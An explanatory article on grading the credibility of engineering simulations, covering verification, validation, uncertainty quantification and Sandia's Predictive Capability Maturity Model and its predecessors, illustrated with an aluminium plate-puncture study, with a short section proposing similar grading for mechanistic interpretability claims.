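# Maturity scoring of simulation credibility: the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, its successors, and a version for mechanistic interpretability

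## What it means to trust a simulation: the basic terms

Engineers use computer simulations to predict how reactors, aircraft and medical implants will behave in conditions that are too costly or dangerous to test. Whether anyone should act on a simulation's result depends on evidence such as who checked the software, how finely the computer divided up the problem, and which experiments support the result. Simulation credibility is the extent to which this evidence justifies relying on the results for a stated use. Since the 2000s, several organisations have graded it with maturity tables, which list the kinds of evidence in rows and score each row on a short scale. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed the best-known table. The model, PCMM for short, came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government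 laboratory whose engineers help maintain nuclear weapons. It has six rows, from the fidelity of the geometry to the treatment of uncertainty. Researchers who try to explain what goes on inside neural networks also need to know how good their evidence is, and a similar table could grade it.

### A plate and a punch

Suppose an engineer must decide whether an aluminium plate will hold when a heavy, blunt object falls on it. Every test destroys a plate, so tests are few, and the engineer relies on a simulation. Corona and Orient (2014), analysts at Sandia, studied such a case in *An Evaluation of the Johnson-Cook Model to Simulate Puncture of 7075* and had enough test results to see how wrong a simulation can be. Their plate is half an inch (13 mm) thick and clamped around its rim over an opening 6.75 inches wide. A round-nosed punch half an inch across strikes it, carrying a mass of 306 pounds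 (139 kg). The quantity of interest, the output the decision depends on, is the threshold velocity, which is the impact speed above which the punch breaks through.

The experimenters struck 19 plates once each and estimated a mean threshold of 10.04 feet per second, about 3 m/s. A 2012 simulation had predicted a threshold 60% higher, roughly 16 ft/s. An engineer who relied on that figure would have judged the plate safe at 14 ft/s, but every plate struck at 10.6 ft/s or faster failed. A 2014 simulation was only 4% too high.

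### From the plate to the code

Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish three models used to get from a real part to a computed number. The conceptual model is a set of decisions about the part, its surroundings, which physical effects matter, which simplifications are permitted and which outputs are wanted. More computation cannot correct a wrong simplification at this stage. In 2012 the analysts chose to treat the aluminium as staying at one temperature and as equally strong however fast it deformed, but the plugs of metal that the punch knocked out were hot to the touch.

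The mathematical model turns those decisions into equations. For the plate these are differential equations of motion, together with conditions at the boundary (the clamped rim), conditions at the start (the speed of the punch) and formulas for the material. Here an analyst can pick the wrong formula, or the right formula with the wrong constants. In 2014 Corona and Orient used the Johnson-Cook formula for the point at which metal breaks:

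failure strain = [d₁ + d₂ exp(d₃η)] × [1 + d₄ ln(strain rate ÷ reference rate)] × [1 + d₅T]

Strain here means accumulated permanent deformation. The symbol η stands for triaxiality, the average stress divided by a measure of the stress that distorts the metal. It is 1/3 when the metal is simply pulled in one direction, zero in pure shear and negative under strong compression. T measures how far the metal has warmed towards its melting point. Analysts find the five constants d₁ to d₅ by fitting the formula to tests on small specimens, a step called calibration.

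The computational model is the version that runs on a computer. It divides the plate into small blocks (the mesh, or grid) and replaces the differential equations with arithmetic on the blocks. Errors can arise because a programmer made a mistake, the blocks are too large, or someone loaded the wrong input file. Oberkampf and colleagues take the last of these seriously because an analysis with hundreds of materials and tens of thousands of runs gives even careful people many chances to make a mistake.

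Errors from different steps can cancel. A coarse mesh may make the plate look too strong while the material formula makes it look too weak. The final number will then look accurate until somebody changes the mesh or the formula, so engineers want separate evidence on each step.

### Verification

*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), defines verification as comparing the numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model. This comparison doesn't involve real aluminium. In *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, Romero calls one branch of verification "code-centric" and the other "application-centric".

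Code verification, the first branch, checks that the software solves its equations correctly. The engineer might run the program on a problem with a known answer, such as the slight bending of a clamped disc under even pressure. Few realistic problems have known answers, so analysts also manufacture test problems. They pick a formula for the solution, work backwards to the loads that would produce it, and feed those loads to the code. As the mesh gets finer, the error should shrink at the theoretical rate. Code verification also includes ordinary software practices, such as version control and repeated automatic tests. These checks cover only the features that the tests exercise. For example, the plate program imitates tearing by deleting blocks whose material has failed, and passing the disc test gives no assurance that this routine is correct.

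Solution verification estimates the numerical and human error in one particular result. Its main tool is grid refinement, for which NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, gives the formulas. Suppose the engineer computes the threshold on three grids, halving the spacing each time, and gets 10.40, 10.10 and 10.025 ft/s. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic clean.) On a fine enough grid the error is roughly C × hᵖ, where h is the spacing, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. With f₁ for the finest grid, f₃ for the coarsest and r = 2 for the refinement ratio:

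p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) ÷ (f₂ − f₁)] ÷ ln r = ln(0.300 ÷ 0.075) ÷ ln 2 = 2

Each halving cuts the error to a quarter. Richardson extrapolation then estimates the value at zero spacing:

f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) ÷ (rᵖ − 1) = 10.025 − 0.075 ÷ 3 = 10.000

The error on the finest grid is therefore about 0.025 ft/s, or 0.25%. The tutorial recommends multiplying this by a safety factor of 1.25 when three grids are available, which widens the error band to about 0.03 ft/s.

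The calculation holds only in the asymptotic range, where the grid is fine enough for C to stay constant. One sign of this is an observed order close to the theoretical one. In the tutorial's example, on the pressure in an engine inlet, the observed order is 1.79 and the theoretical order is 2. The tutorial also offers a check that compares the error bands of successive grid pairs, with a ratio near 1 indicating the asymptotic range. But when p is calculated from the same three grids, that ratio reduces algebraically to f₁ ÷ f₂, so it is near 1 whenever the two finest results are close. A fourth grid is a better test, and here it should give about 10.006.

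Corona and Orient ran the 2014 model of the real plate with blocks 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 inches wide, and got thresholds of about 11.3, 10.5 and 11.4 ft/s. Because the threshold fell and then rose, the formula for p would require the logarithm of a negative number, so there is no order of convergence and no extrapolated value. One likely reason is that the metal tore along bands about 0.004 inches wide, narrower than even the smallest block. Corona and Orient judged the mesh effect, about 8%, relatively mild and kept the middle mesh, which took an hour and a half to run, compared with twelve hours for the finest. They also describe all three results as within 10% of the measurement, but by their own table the coarsest and finest meshes gave thresholds 12 to 14% above the mean, and the 4% figure applies only to the middle mesh.

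### Validation

Validation measures how well a model's results agree with observations of the real system, but people also use the word more loosely. The US Department of Defense calls a model "validated" if its accuracy has been measured, it can in principle be used over its whole intended range, and it is accurate enough for that use. Oberkampf and colleagues use "validation" only for the measurement of accuracy. They treat prediction for new conditions as part of uncertainty quantification, and they leave the question of whether a model is accurate enough to the people making the decision, since the answer depends on budgets, deadlines and tolerance for risk. The distinction matters to the engineer with the plate, because a model can be very accurate even when the plate it describes is too weak.

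The 2014 result has some value as validation because the constants in the failure formula came from small specimens, not from the punctured plates. But the analysts already knew the answer they were trying to reach, and three plausible fits to the specimen data gave thresholds of 6.5 to 7, 9.5 to 10 and 10.5 to 11 ft/s. They chose the fit with the highest threshold because it matched the small specimens best. That is a respectable reason, but the spread shows how much the result depended on the choice. Results were worse in a later exercise, in which five Sandia teams predicted the puncture of aluminium structures. Kramer reports in *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* that the predicted critical velocities varied widely but had the right order of magnitude, and that every team underpredicted the extent of the damage.

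Observations come from tests of different scope. A separate-effects test isolates part of the problem, for example by stretching a small rod, a notched rod or a heated rod. An integral-effects test puts the complete system through the real event, with every effect acting at once. Striking the clamped plate is an integral-effects test if the plate is the product, but only a step towards one if the product is a container with a curved wall. Engineers need both kinds of test. For example, the 2012 model underestimated the strength of the notched rods but overestimated the speed needed to puncture the plate, so anyone who had seen only the rod tests would have thought the model erred on the safe side.

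A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which somebody has compared it with observations. Its application domain is the range in which people will use it. For the plate, the validation domain was one thickness, one alloy, one shape of punch and speeds from 6.7 to 11.6 ft/s. A calculation for a thinner plate or a sharp-edged punch falls outside that domain. According to *validation domain*, an explanatory entry from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, the ASME standards treat such a calculation as an extrapolation, which calls for added uncertainty or new experiments.

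A model may be extrapolating even when its outward conditions look familiar. All of Corona and Orient's failure data came from specimens under tension, with triaxiality above 1/3, but the plug breaks out of the plate mainly in shear, with triaxiality near zero or a little below. With the constants they adopted, the formula gives a failure strain of about 0.21 at a triaxiality of 1/3 and 0.345 at zero, for slow loading at room temperature. They had no test to support the second figure and said that shear tests were needed. Ten years later, Smith and Corona (2024) reported such a test in *Calibration of AL7075 with Plate-Puncture Predictions*. They squeezed hat-shaped specimens so that a thin ligament of metal sheared under pressure, and used the results to help calibrate a new failure model. They reserved the puncture experiments for validation, and also widened the validation domain by using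 several punch shapes, punch diameters and plate thicknesses.

### Uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification identifies the sources of uncertainty and computes their effect on the result. The engineer lists the uncertain inputs, gives each a range or a probability distribution, runs the simulation many times with different values, and studies the spread in the results. A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs cause most of that spread. For the plate, the choice of failure fit changed the threshold by several feet per second, while a small correction to d₄ changed it by less than 1%.

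Some of the spread is aleatory uncertainty, or inherent variation. One plate survived a blow at 10.5 ft/s and another, nominally identical, failed at 9.7 ft/s. If plate strengths follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation of 0.445 ft/s puts the strengths of 95% of such plates between 9.2 and 10.9 ft/s. Other parts of the spread are epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. For example, the friction between punch and plate is uncertain. A handbook gives a coefficient of 0.47 for aluminium on mild steel, while Corona and Orient used 0.4 for most runs. Epistemic uncertainty also includes model-form uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the equations are of the right kind.

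Oberkampf and colleagues want the two kinds of uncertainty kept apart because they call for different responses. More testing can settle the friction coefficient, but the engineer needs a safety margin for the variation between plates, which testing will not reduce. Both kinds can also be present in the same quantity. The estimate of the standard deviation was still falling when the 19 tests ended, so the analysts had too little data to be certain of the size of an inherent variation.

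The 2012 study quantified its uncertainty by carrying the scatter of its tension tests through the simulation and drawing 95% confidence bands. The bands were far too narrow to cover the 60% error. An uncertainty band covers only the sources of uncertainty that analysts include, and these bands presumably left out the chance that the model itself was wrong.

### Ranking the physics

To decide where to spend effort, engineers often begin with a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table, or PIRT. It lists the physical effects at work in the intended use and ranks each by importance. Next to that it rates the adequacy of the mathematical model, of its implementation in the code and of its validation. Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, in *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, print the final PIRT of a Sandia project on punches and plates much like the case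 above:

| Phenomenon | Importance | Mathematical model | Code | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large permanent deformation of metal | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Ductile failure of the material | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Contact | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Friction between punch and plate | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Enforcement of boundary conditions | Low (at first High) | High | High | Low |
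| Inertial loads | High | High | High | Medium |

The more important an effect is, the higher the adequacy rating it needs. For a highly important effect, only a high rating is acceptable, a medium one is marginal, and a low one is a gap that the project must deal with. For an effect of low importance, any rating is acceptable. At the start, two effects, ductile failure and the boundary conditions, had unacceptable gaps in validation. The model held the plate rigidly at its boundary, but the real plate might have been slipping in its clamp. The experimenters inspected the clamping, concluded that the plate was not slipping, and lowered the importance of the boundary conditions from high to low, which closed the gap without any change to the model.

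A PIRT is a table of expert judgements, so an effect that nobody lists gets no rating. None of the six rows covers heating of the metal, yet Corona and Orient found that including it in the model improved their prediction.

### Claims about mechanisms in neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover it from the network's internal activity. The result is a mechanistic claim, a statement that particular internal parts produce a behaviour in a particular way. For example, if a language model reliably closes brackets with the right symbol, a researcher might claim that a few units in the early layers store which bracket is open and that a later unit uses that information. A circuit is a set of connected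 parts, like these, that is claimed to carry out one behaviour.

The usual test is an ablation, in which the researcher removes a part's activity, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average over many texts, and looks at what changes. If the model closes brackets wrongly but otherwise writes as before, the part probably matters for closing brackets. Researchers also build surrogates, which are simpler models that stand in for the network or a piece of it. For example, they might replace one layer with a component whose units are easier to label, then compare the outputs before and after. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or surrogate reproduces what the original network does.

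A claim about a circuit stands in for the network much as a simulation stands in for the plate. It leaves out nearly everything and is useful only if the omissions do not matter for its purpose. Most of the engineer's questions therefore apply to it too. Did the analysis software compute what the researcher believes it computed? Does the result hold with a different replacement value or a larger sample of texts? Does the claim predict behaviour on texts that were not used to form it, and do those texts resemble the ones the network will process in use? Each question has weaker and stronger answers, so the evidence can be graded.

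Interpretability researchers can run the same network thousands of times and read every number inside it, whereas Sandia had only 19 plates. But engineers start from laws of mechanics that hold for every plate, and nobody yet has comparable equations for what a trained network has learned.

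## Grading scales for software, technology and simulation before 2007

Graded scales of engineering quality are older than the PCMM, and the first ones were not written for simulation. Customers for software or space hardware often have to commit money before the product exists, so they want a standard way to describe how well a supplier works or how mature a technology is. In the early 2000s simulation specialists began writing their own scales, and in 2006 a team at Sandia tried to adapt the scale for space hardware to simulation codes.

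### Software suppliers and space hardware

In 1987 the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense, began developing the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) to improve software quality. The CMM rates software organisations on five levels. At the lowest level, success depends on individual effort, and at the highest, the organisation measures its methods and keeps improving them. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), covers engineering, process management, project management and support. Both models grade the processes an organisation uses. Orderly processes should lead to better programs, but a high level does not prove that any particular program is good.

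In CMMI, verification means checking that a piece of work meets its written requirements, and validation means showing that a product does its job in its intended environment. A puncture code could meet every written requirement and still give a poor answer on a coarse mesh. Oberkampf and colleagues write that these definitions proved "of little utility" for simulation, and that the Department of Defense and the engineering societies therefore wrote their own.

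NASA's Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs), which date from the late 1980s, grade a product from 1 to 9 and are meant to reduce the risk of buying technology that isn't ready. Bailey and Mitchell, who wrote a reference set of definitions for Sandia, describe the levels as independent of the technology being graded. Another Sandia team tested this in 2006, and Clay, Marburger and colleagues (2007) report the result in *Modeling and Simulation Technology Readiness Levels*. The table shows shortened versions of the Department of Defense's hardware levels and the simulation levels that Clay's team wrote.

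| Level | Hardware | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Basic principles identified |
| 2 | Application proposed, without proof | Concept or application proposed |
| 3 | Separate elements studied in the laboratory | Proof of concept begun |
| 4 | Components work together in the laboratory | Concept shown on a toy problem |
| 5 | Components tested in a simulated environment | Key elements shown on a realistic problem |
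| 6 | Prototype tested in a relevant environment | System model shown on a realistic problem |
| 7 | Prototype tested in an operational environment | System shown on a realistic problem in production |
| 8 | Finished system qualified by tests | Finished system qualified by tests in production |
| 9 | Finished system proven on missions | Finished system in continuing production use |

### Readiness levels for simulation codes

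Clay's team had hoped to give each simulation capability a fixed level, but soon gave this up because a code's readiness depends on the problem and the user. Their first definitions used the hardware wording with modest changes, and people who tried them in four field trials found them vague. The team then borrowed much of the language of the PCMM, which other Sandia staff were still drafting. The new table had nine columns, including verification, validation, geometry and the user's qualifications.

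To assign a level, an analyst names a specific problem and draws a tree of the software, hardware and expertise needed to solve it. The analyst then scores each item at the bottom of the tree in every column that applies, and the lowest score becomes the item's level. An item that scores 3 for its physical models, 9 for geometry and 6 for everything else is therefore at level 3. Three analysts each drew a tree in under an hour and assigned the levels in less than three more hours.

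The lowest-score rule penalised sensible simplifications. Sometimes a moderately detailed geometry was enough to match the test data, but using it limited the level to 5 or 6. The nine levels were also finer than the evidence supported. The verification column, for instance, has only four descriptors for nine levels, so analysts must use their own discretion to choose between neighbouring levels. Roy Hogan, one of the three analysts, pointed out that problems can appear when the parts are put together even if each part is sound. The project's steering committee could not agree on how to combine the levels of the parts into one, and the team set the question aside.

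Two of the analysts worried about how managers would use the numbers. Managers might take a low level as a sign of bad work and cut a group's funding, or take a high level as a sign that a code was finished and needed no more money. Neither reading follows from the definitions, but a busy manager could easily arrive at both.

A more basic mismatch was also that an aircraft instrument is made in many copies to a specification, such as its size, its weight and the forces it must withstand, whereas a simulation code keeps changing and nearly every analysis is a one-off. Clay and colleagues concluded that people could assign levels with reasonable reliability, but that a single number leaves out critical information. They recommended readiness levels only as an addition to a PCMM assessment. Their evidence for reliability is weaker than their evidence that information is lost, because each analyst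 rated a different problem, so the trials could not test whether two assessors would agree.

Some researchers still favor single-number scores. *Model validation levels* (Stafford, Provost and Jones, 2025) proposes a score from zero to nine for how valid a model is for a given use.

### Scales made for simulation

Scott Harmon and Simone Youngblood based their 2003 scale on the idea that validation produces only information. The quality of that information depends on whether it is correct, whether it is complete, and how confident people can be that it is correct for the intended use. They graded five inputs to validation: the conceptual model, the verification results, the simulation results, the criteria for success, and the "referent", which is whatever the analysts compare the simulation with. As Oberkampf and colleagues list them, the six levels, from lowest to highest, are having no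 idea, "It works, trust me", representing the right things, representing them completely enough, representing them accurately enough, and being confident that the simulation is valid.

Harmon and Youngblood set out to grade a process, but their use of the word "enough" makes fitness for use part of the grade, and their top level describes a state of confidence. They followed the Department of Defense's broad sense of "validated", which includes being accurate enough for the job. The department also accepts another computer code or an expert's opinion as a referent (the standard a simulation is compared with), so in principle a simulation could score well without any comparison with a physical test.

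In *Validation, Uncertainty, and Quantitative Reliability at Confidence (QRC)* (2002), Logan and Nitta of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented a graded scale for nuclear weapons work, with a "ver meter" for verification and a "val meter" for validation. The bottom rung of the ver meter is "It has a name" and the next is "It has a new name". Higher rungs include a user's manual, version control, and tests that cover 90% of various parts of the code. The ver meter mostly grades a product, the code, by how much of it somebody has checked.

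The val meter is harder to classify. Its lowest level is a program that runs its first time step, and its third is "There is blind trust in the result". Further up, analysts calibrate the model, refine the mesh, and validate components and then whole systems. At the top, the model's uncertainty is negligible. The scale combines facts about the program, the attitude of its users, the work of the analysts and the accuracy of the answer. It also puts these in a fixed order, so a model with well-validated components and no mesh study has no obvious level. Fitness for use was also part of the plan for the val meter. Logan and Nitta (2004), in *Verification & Validation*, describe adequacy for the intended application as a balance between rigour and expediency.

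In 2004 Martin Pilch and four colleagues at Sandia created a table for grading simulation projects. Its nine rows follow a project from start to finish: the request for service, the project plan, the technical plan, the review of that plan, the assessment of the calculation, solution verification, uncertainty quantification, acceptance, and archiving. Its four columns are levels of formality suited to different uses: research, weapon design, supporting the qualification of a component (the official finding that it is fit for service), and qualification that relies heavily on simulation. Each cell describes what the team should have achieved. The table grades a process, but its columns are named after uses, so anyone who knows what decision the simulation will inform also knows which level the project should reach.

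### NASA's interim standard

NASA issued an interim standard for models and simulations in 2006, as part of its response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA wanted to properly inform people making critical decisions, such as whether to launch a shuttle, about how credible the simulation results were. The standard offered two scales, A2 and A3, with the same four levels: research, development, production and rigorous. A2 had seven elements: code verification, solution verification, validation, predictive capability, technical review, process control, and the qualifications of the people involved. A3 had 15, grouped by whether the simulation fit its intended use, was built well and was used correctly.

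Blattnig, Green and colleagues, the engineers behind A2, explained their reasoning and revised some details in a later paper, *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*. They argue that a result such as "4.0 ± 0.1 with 95% confidence" is neither credible nor incredible by itself. A decision maker also needs to know how rigorously the result was produced and whether an uncertainty of 0.1 is small enough for the purpose. The scale covers only rigour, because the acceptable uncertainty varies from one decision to the next.

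On their scale for solution verification, level 1 means little or no checking. At level 2, experts judge the numerical error from similar problems. At level 3, analysts estimate it on the actual application for more than half of the results that affect a critical decision, and at level 4 they put rigorous bounds on it for all of them. Corona and Orient's plate simulation, with three meshes and no order of convergence, would probably be at level 3. An assessor can assign that level without knowing whether an error of 8% matters.

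The project states the level it needs separately from the scale. Blattnig and colleagues propose a chart with a bar for the level achieved on each element and a line for the level required. A simulation at level 3 might fall short for a project to certify a container for dangerous material, which requires 4, but be sufficient for an early design study, which requires 2. They argue that building the requirements into the scale would make it little more than a checklist for one project.

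They concede that a low-rated result will sometimes be closer to the truth than a high-rated one. They assume that more rigorous work generally deserves more trust, which is plausible, but the scale itself provides no evidence for it.

### The Sandia diagnosis

Oberkampf and colleagues tried to use the earlier approaches before they proposed their own. They mainly complained that it was unclear what the scores meant and what anyone should do with them. They thought this was chiefly because the approaches didn't separate the quality of the simulation work from the quality of its results. For example, if a team carefully compares its model with 19 punctured plates and finds an error of 60%, the validation work is good even though the model is inaccurate. On Harmon and Youngblood's scale, the simulation results could not reach the level for sufficient accuracy, and a reader who saw only the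 low score might conclude that the team had been careless.

Oberkampf and colleagues also object to scales that mix the maturity of the work with the maturity a user requires. Suppose one customer can tolerate a 20% error in the threshold velocity and another only 5%. A model with a 10% error is accurate enough only for the first customer, so its score would depend on the customer even though the evidence is the same. They accept that some users would prefer a score that includes adequacy, since it would seem to make their decisions easier, but they think it invites misuse.

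Of the four approaches the Sandia report compares, only NASA's kept adequacy out of the assessment and dealt with it afterwards, which the report calls "a major step forward". This praise fits A2 better than A3, which has a group of elements on fitness for use. The praise also came from collaborators. The Sandia report thanks all six engineers who wrote the A2 paper, and that paper names the Sandia work as a particular influence on its categories. Some of the report's criticism applied to Sandia's own work, since Pilch and Trucano had both helped write the 2004 formality table.

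The vocabulary for this diagnosis came from outside engineering. In 1996 Wang and Strong published a large survey of people who use information, in which they sorted the qualities that users value into four kinds:

- intrinsic quality, such as accuracy and objectivity
- contextual quality, such as relevance and completeness
- representational quality, such as being easy to interpret
- accessibility, which includes security

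Oberkampf and colleagues agreed with Harmon and Youngblood that simulation produces information, so they applied these categories to it. They had faulted the older scales on interpretability, which is a representational quality. For their own levels they drew on the intrinsic and contextual categories, so the evidence should become more accurate, objective, plentiful and detailed as a simulation effort matures. They left out believability and reputation, which Wang and Strong also count as intrinsic. The survey covered users of information in general, so it gave the Sandia group a way to sort their ideas but could not show that engineers would find the resulting levels useful.

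*Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (Pilch, 2006) presented an early version of the PCMM table. Its stated goal was to measure "maturity of evidence (not adequacy of results)", but its columns still ran from high risk tolerance, for scoping studies, to high risk aversion, for qualification. In the 2007 PCMM report, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano rejected a scale based on risk because assessing the risks of a complex system is a costly study in its own right, risk tolerance varies between decision makers, and asking whether a risk is acceptable brings the requirement back into the assessment. They numbered the columns 0 to 3 instead, and used risk only as guidance on the kinds of decision for which each level is commonly appropriate.

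## The 2007 Predictive Capability Maturity Model: elements, levels and scoring rules

A PCMM assessment covers one simulation effort, for one stated use, on one date. An assessor compares the work with the descriptors for six elements and scores each element from 0 to 3. Oberkampf and colleagues want the scores to record the actual state of the work, not a level that the team has "nearly" attained or that would look good in a review. They also want each element scored by people who know it in detail, though they accept that a project manager who knows the whole effort can sometimes fill in the entire table. These assessors will often have done the work themselves, so a PCMM assessment is largely a self-assessment, although the higher levels require other people to have reviewed the work.

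The choice of rows was still changing in the spring of 2007. In an April conference talk, *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*, Oberkampf (2007) argued against measuring progress by the number of blocks in a mesh, the number of atoms in a simulation or the size of the vortices it can resolve. He put more weight on how well engineers can answer three older questions from risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. His list of contributors to predictive capability therefore began with identifying the scenarios a system must survive. The October report has no row for this. The assessor has to specify the system's environment (normal, abnormal or hostile) before scoring, and doubts about scenarios count among the uncertain inputs in the last row.

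Unlike NASA's A2 scale, the PCMM also has no element for the qualifications of the people involved. Oberkampf and colleagues value experienced analysts, but think that a large analysis cannot depend on a few rare individuals. They also left out documentation and traceability, because these prove that evidence exists without improving it. However, an outsider needs the documents to check a score, and regulators of nuclear reactors and waste stores insist on them.

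The textbook chapter *Maturity assessment of modeling and simulation* (Roy, 2010) took much of its material from the 2007 report, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) still describes the PCMM by the report's six elements.

### The table

The original table has 24 cells with up to five descriptors in each. The version below is shorter and leaves out peer review, which in every row is none at levels 0 and 1, some at level 2, and independent review at level 3.

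| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little resemblance to the real system | Main components, heavily simplified | Main components in detail, plus some minor ones | Everything as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Pure curve fits or unknown formulas; no coupling between effects | Some physics-based models, with calibration on related systems | Physics-based models of all important processes; much calibration; one-way coupling | Physics-based models throughout; little calibration; two-way coupling |
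| Code verification | Hardly any tests or software procedures | Managed code, routine tests, a few benchmarks | Order of convergence known for some algorithms; benchmarks for some features | The same for all important algorithms and features |
| Solution verification | Numerical error large or unknown | Rough idea of the error; analysts check their own inputs and outputs | Small estimated error in some quantities of interest; independent check of inputs and outputs | Small error in all important quantities; independent repeat of important runs |
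| Model validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Comparisons not directly relevant to the use; large or unknown experimental uncertainty | Known accuracy for some key quantities; good grasp of uncertainty in most separate-effects tests | Known accuracy for all important quantities in relevant conditions; good grasp of uncertainty in all tests |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Single runs with fixed inputs | Both kinds of uncertainty mixed together; informal sensitivity studies; many strong assumptions | The two kinds kept apart; sensitivity to most parameters measured; some strong assumptions | Full treatment of both kinds; sensitivity to parameters and models; no significant assumptions |

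The columns also give examples of suitable uses. Level 0 commonly suits a scoping study, level 1 suits preliminary design, and level 2 suits work that supports the qualification of a component. Level 3 suits decisions that rest mainly on simulation because the complete system cannot be tested enough.

### Geometry and physics

Representation and geometric fidelity concerns how much of the real object the model includes. At level 0, the analyst draws whatever is simple and convenient. At level 1, the main components have definite dimensions, but the model may ignore gaps between parts, changes of material and surface finish. Level 2 adds most of the other components, along with important imperfections from assembly, wear or damage. At level 3, the model matches the object as built, down to the smallest scale that matters for the modeled physics. Pilch illustrated the trend toward greater detail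 with Sandia's structural models, which had grown in ten years from 200 degrees of freedom (the independent numbers that the computer solves for) to more than ten million. Some simulations have no shape in this sense. For an electrical model, the row covers the detail of the circuit diagram, and for a model of moving agents it might cover the terrain.

In the draft of this row that Pilch presented in 2006, a simplified geometry could reach the top column if the analysts had justified it by comparison with the most detailed one. The 2007 table dropped this option, so a team that models every bolt, finds that the bolts make no difference and removes them can lose points unless the assessor agrees that bolts are below the relevant scale. Later Sandia guidance went back to rewarding the comparison. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Mullins, Beghini and colleagues, 2018) asks whether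 analysts have run at least two versions with different amounts of detail.

For physics and material model fidelity, the assessor looks at where the equations come from, how much calibration they need, how far they extrapolate beyond the data, and how the physical effects influence one another. At level 0, the model's form is unknown or the model is just a statistical fit to measurements. Pilch gives a low-fidelity example in which engineers test a structure with a blast, adjust the model's overall stiffness and damping until it matches the result, and then use it to predict other conditions. The stiffness and damping values are "knobs" that stand in for missing or unknown physics, so there is little reason to expect the same settings to work under other conditions.

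At level 1, parts of the model follow from physical principles, but important parameters come from data on closely related systems. At level 2, every important process has a physics-based model. Analysts may calibrate the inputs to these models but must not correct the outputs to match the data. At level 3, the models need little calibration, and any extrapolation must rest on well-understood physics.

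The kind of test used for calibration matters too. Suppose analysts calibrate one model on small stretched specimens and another on punctured plates, and both agree equally well with experiments. Oberkampf and colleagues credit the first with more predictive capability. The second model's agreement comes partly from the calibration itself, which the analysts may have to repeat whenever the design changes.

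Coupling means that one physical effect influences another. For example, when a punch deforms a plate, the deformation heats the metal. A model with one-way coupling computes this heating but not its effect on the deformation. A model with two-way coupling also computes how the heat softens the metal, which changes further deformation and heating.

These two rows mainly grade what is in the model, while the other four grade how well people have checked it. A team can raise both scores from 0 to 1 by building a more elaborate model, without checking anything. This fits poorly with the stated aim of measuring the maturity of evidence. It also lends some support to a view that Oberkampf and colleagues "flatly reject", that a simulation with more detailed physics must have more predictive capability. They answer that physics is one contributor among several, which is presumably why a model with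 perfect physics and no other merits would score [0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0].

### Code and solution verification

In code verification, a team moves from level 0 to level 1 when it keeps most of its software under formal management and regularly runs tests that exercise a high percentage of the lines of code. At this level, it has compared the code with only a few benchmark solutions (problems with highly accurate known answers). At level 2, it systematically uses benchmarks to find the observed order of convergence of some algorithms and to test some of the program's features. At level 3, it has done this for all the important algorithms and features.

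Pilch describes such a test, in which Sandia staff ran a code on a manufactured two-dimensional problem with a theoretical order of 3. The observed order was 2.93 with four-sided blocks and 2.89 with one arrangement of triangles, both close to theory. It was only 2.18 with another arrangement of triangles, so somebody would need to find out why before relying on that arrangement.

Another of his examples shows how much a respectable set of tests can miss. An application uses ten features of two codes, and three verification tests exercise four, two and four of them, so every feature appears in one test. But faults can also arise when features work together. A test with n features covers 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, counting each feature alone as a combination, so the share that the three tests cover is:

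(15 + 3 + 15) ÷ (2¹⁰ − 1) = 33 ÷ 1,023 ≈ 3.2%

A single test with all ten features would score 100% on this count, even though its failure would not reveal which feature was at fault. The 2006 draft required significant coverage of interactions for the top column. Level 3 in the 2007 table requires benchmarks for "all important" features, but only the accompanying text makes clear that these include features such as two-way coupling. An assessor using only the table could easily give the code in this example a 3.

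Solution verification assesses numerical errors from sources such as the mesh, the time steps, rounding and the use of too few random samples. At level 0, any statement about these errors is an opinion. At level 1, the analysts might vary the mesh to see how much the results change, and they check their own input and output files. Level 2 requires a quantitative estimate showing that the error is small for some quantities of interest under some conditions, and someone with a degree of independence must check the files.

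At level 3, the estimates cover all important quantities over the whole range of the application, and independent analysts repeat the important simulations. Because these analysts use the same software, they can catch a wrong input file or a misread output but will probably reproduce any fault in the code. The plate simulation by Corona and Orient would probably score 1 on this row, because its three meshes gave no sound estimate of the remaining error.

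### Validation and uncertainty

At level 0 in model validation, a team has made few or no comparisons with measurements. At level 1, it has made some numerical comparisons, but for the wrong quantity or under the wrong conditions, and the experimental uncertainty is mostly guessed. At level 2, the team has measured the model's accuracy for some key quantities, using separate-effects tests and a limited number of integral-effects tests. It knows the experimental uncertainty well for the separate-effects tests but not for the integral-effects tests. Level 3 requires an extensive set of both kinds of test, covering all important quantities, with integral-effects tests on hardware very similar to the real system.

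Under the text accompanying the table, some level 3 predictions of separate-effects tests, and most of integral-effects tests, should be "blind", meaning the analysts commit to a prediction before they see the measurement. Corona and Orient already knew the threshold velocity when they ran their 2014 model, so their comparison would not count as blind. The table cell omits this condition, which matters because blind prediction is one of the few safeguards against analysts who stop adjusting a model once it gives the right answer.

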